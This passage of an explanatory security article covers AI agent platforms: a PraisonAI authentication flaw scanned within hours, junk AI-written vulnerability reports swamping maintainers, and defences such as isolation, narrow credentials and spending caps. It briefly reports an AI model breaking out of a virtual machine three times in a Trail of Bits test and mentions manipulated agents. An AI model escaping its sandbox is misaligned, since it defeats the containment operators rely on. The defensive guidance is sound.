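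Attackers can be much faster. On 11 May 2026, GitHub published an advisory for CVE-2026-44338, a flaw in an old server component of PraisonAI. The component had authentication turned off by default, so anyone who could reach it could list the operator's agents and start their configured work. The security company Sysdig, which runs systems to detect attacks, recorded the first request aimed at the flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-44338*).

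That request confirmed that the login could be bypassed. The scanner didn't start any agent's work, so this was closer to reconnaissance than a full attack, although Clark calls it exploitation. The results would still give an attacker a list of machines to return to. Updating at once might not have helped, because the newest release on PyPI when the advisory appeared, 4.6.33, was vulnerable. Operators who had just installed 4.6.32 to close the missed tool-loading route also had this flaw.

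CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw seems to have been exploited less. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reports no confirmed widespread exploitation. One likely reason is that an attacker had to get the operator to open a malicious page, while a scanner can test thousands of PraisonAI servers without anyone's help. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed OpenClaw instances to earlier breaches, according to SiliconANGLE, but this doesn't establish that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

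An operator should patch a flaw within hours if strangers can reach it without logging in. Flaws that require a paired device or an existing login can usually wait for the next planned update, unless people the operator doesn't fully trust already have that access.

### The load on maintainers

Finding flaws has become easier much faster than fixing them has. Patch the Planet, the programme that reviewed OpenClaw, keeps a running count that lists 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases. Trail of Bits and its partners had written patches for 679 of them, and the projects had accepted patches for 472, or 23% of the reported issues. Engineers had already checked these reports, so most of the outstanding issues are real.

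Maintainers also have to deal with reports that nobody has checked. At half an hour each, the 746 reports that OpenClaw closed as invalid in early 2026 would have taken 373 hours, or more than nine working weeks. OpenClaw says that most of its maintainers have day jobs.

Christopher Robinson, the technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, warns that more and more people who report flaws can't answer maintainers' follow-up questions, according to Digital Today, which cites Axios. OpenClaw adds to the problem because its users can have it analyse other projects and submit reports automatically. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits says that other AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but almost always wrong about the project's security model.

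The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. They also left the reporting service HackerOne but returned a month later because receiving reports through email and GitHub worked less well than they expected. Ending payments removes one reason to send junk reports, though it may discourage some skilled researchers.

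A patch attached to a security report may not save maintainers work. *Agent Security Slop*, a set of third-party notes about the reports OpenClaw receives, warns that the attached fixes are usually bad and can break the product if maintainers rush to merge them. GitHub describes OpenClaw maintainers who use AI tools to review AI-written contributions and often correct the code themselves. This is a sensible use of limited time, but an AI reviewer can miss the same second route to a flaw that the AI author missed.

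A reviewer who finds a flaw can help the maintainers by naming the exact version, the boundary in the trust model that the flaw crosses, and the other entry points already checked for the same mistake. The report should also include a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

### What to do before a fix exists

If the flaw is in an optional component, the operator can turn that component off. If strangers can reach the flaw over the network, the operator can close the port or restrict the port to a private network. For flaws that nobody has published yet, the operator can only limit the damage in advance.

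The Reddit users in the study by Akhond and colleagues often gave advice of this kind. Isolation accounted for 17% of their suggestions, and credential management and network restrictions for 10% each. The researchers conclude that users often compensate for safeguards the platform lacks, and argue that these protections should be built in. That seems right, but operators already running the platform still have to apply them themselves.

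| Measure | What it limits | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A separate operating-system account, with separate accounts for email and other services | The files and logins the agent can reach | Misuse of anything shared with those accounts |
| An isolated machine | Damage to the operator's other programs and files | Misuse of credentials stored there, or attacks on other devices if the network allows them |
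| Narrow credentials | What anyone can do with a stolen or misused key | Harm within the key's permissions |
| A spending cap at the model provider | The size of the bill | Harmful tool calls, or an attacker using up the budget |

A separate account on the same computer is easy to set up, but it relies on the operating system to keep accounts apart. A separate physical machine is safer. A virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer in software, is in between, and an AI model broke out of one three times in a test by Trail of Bits. None of these helps much if the operator signs the agent in to a personal email account or attaches a folder of private documents.

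Credentials with narrow permissions help protect outside services, which isolation doesn't protect. One Reddit user suggested giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a person can review before accepting. A manipulated agent could still propose bad code, but it couldn't merge the code or delete the project. Even read-only access is risky, because an agent that can read all of the operator's email can also leak it. The operator should use a separate key for each service, so that replacing one after a leak doesn't interrupt the others.

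The operator should set the spending cap with the provider because the platform's own accounting can fail, as Paperclip's did. According to Clark, the easiest way to abuse the PraisonAI server flaw is to run up the operator's model bill. Provider caps can also take effect late, so the operator should set the cap below the largest acceptable loss. Giving the agent a separate provider account or project would also stop an attacker from using up the budget for the operator's other work.

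Installing a fix doesn't undo earlier access. Clark advises PraisonAI users to replace any credentials named in their agents' configuration file and to check their model bills from 11 May onwards. The bills are especially useful because a stranger's successful request looked the same as a legitimate one in PraisonAI's own logs.
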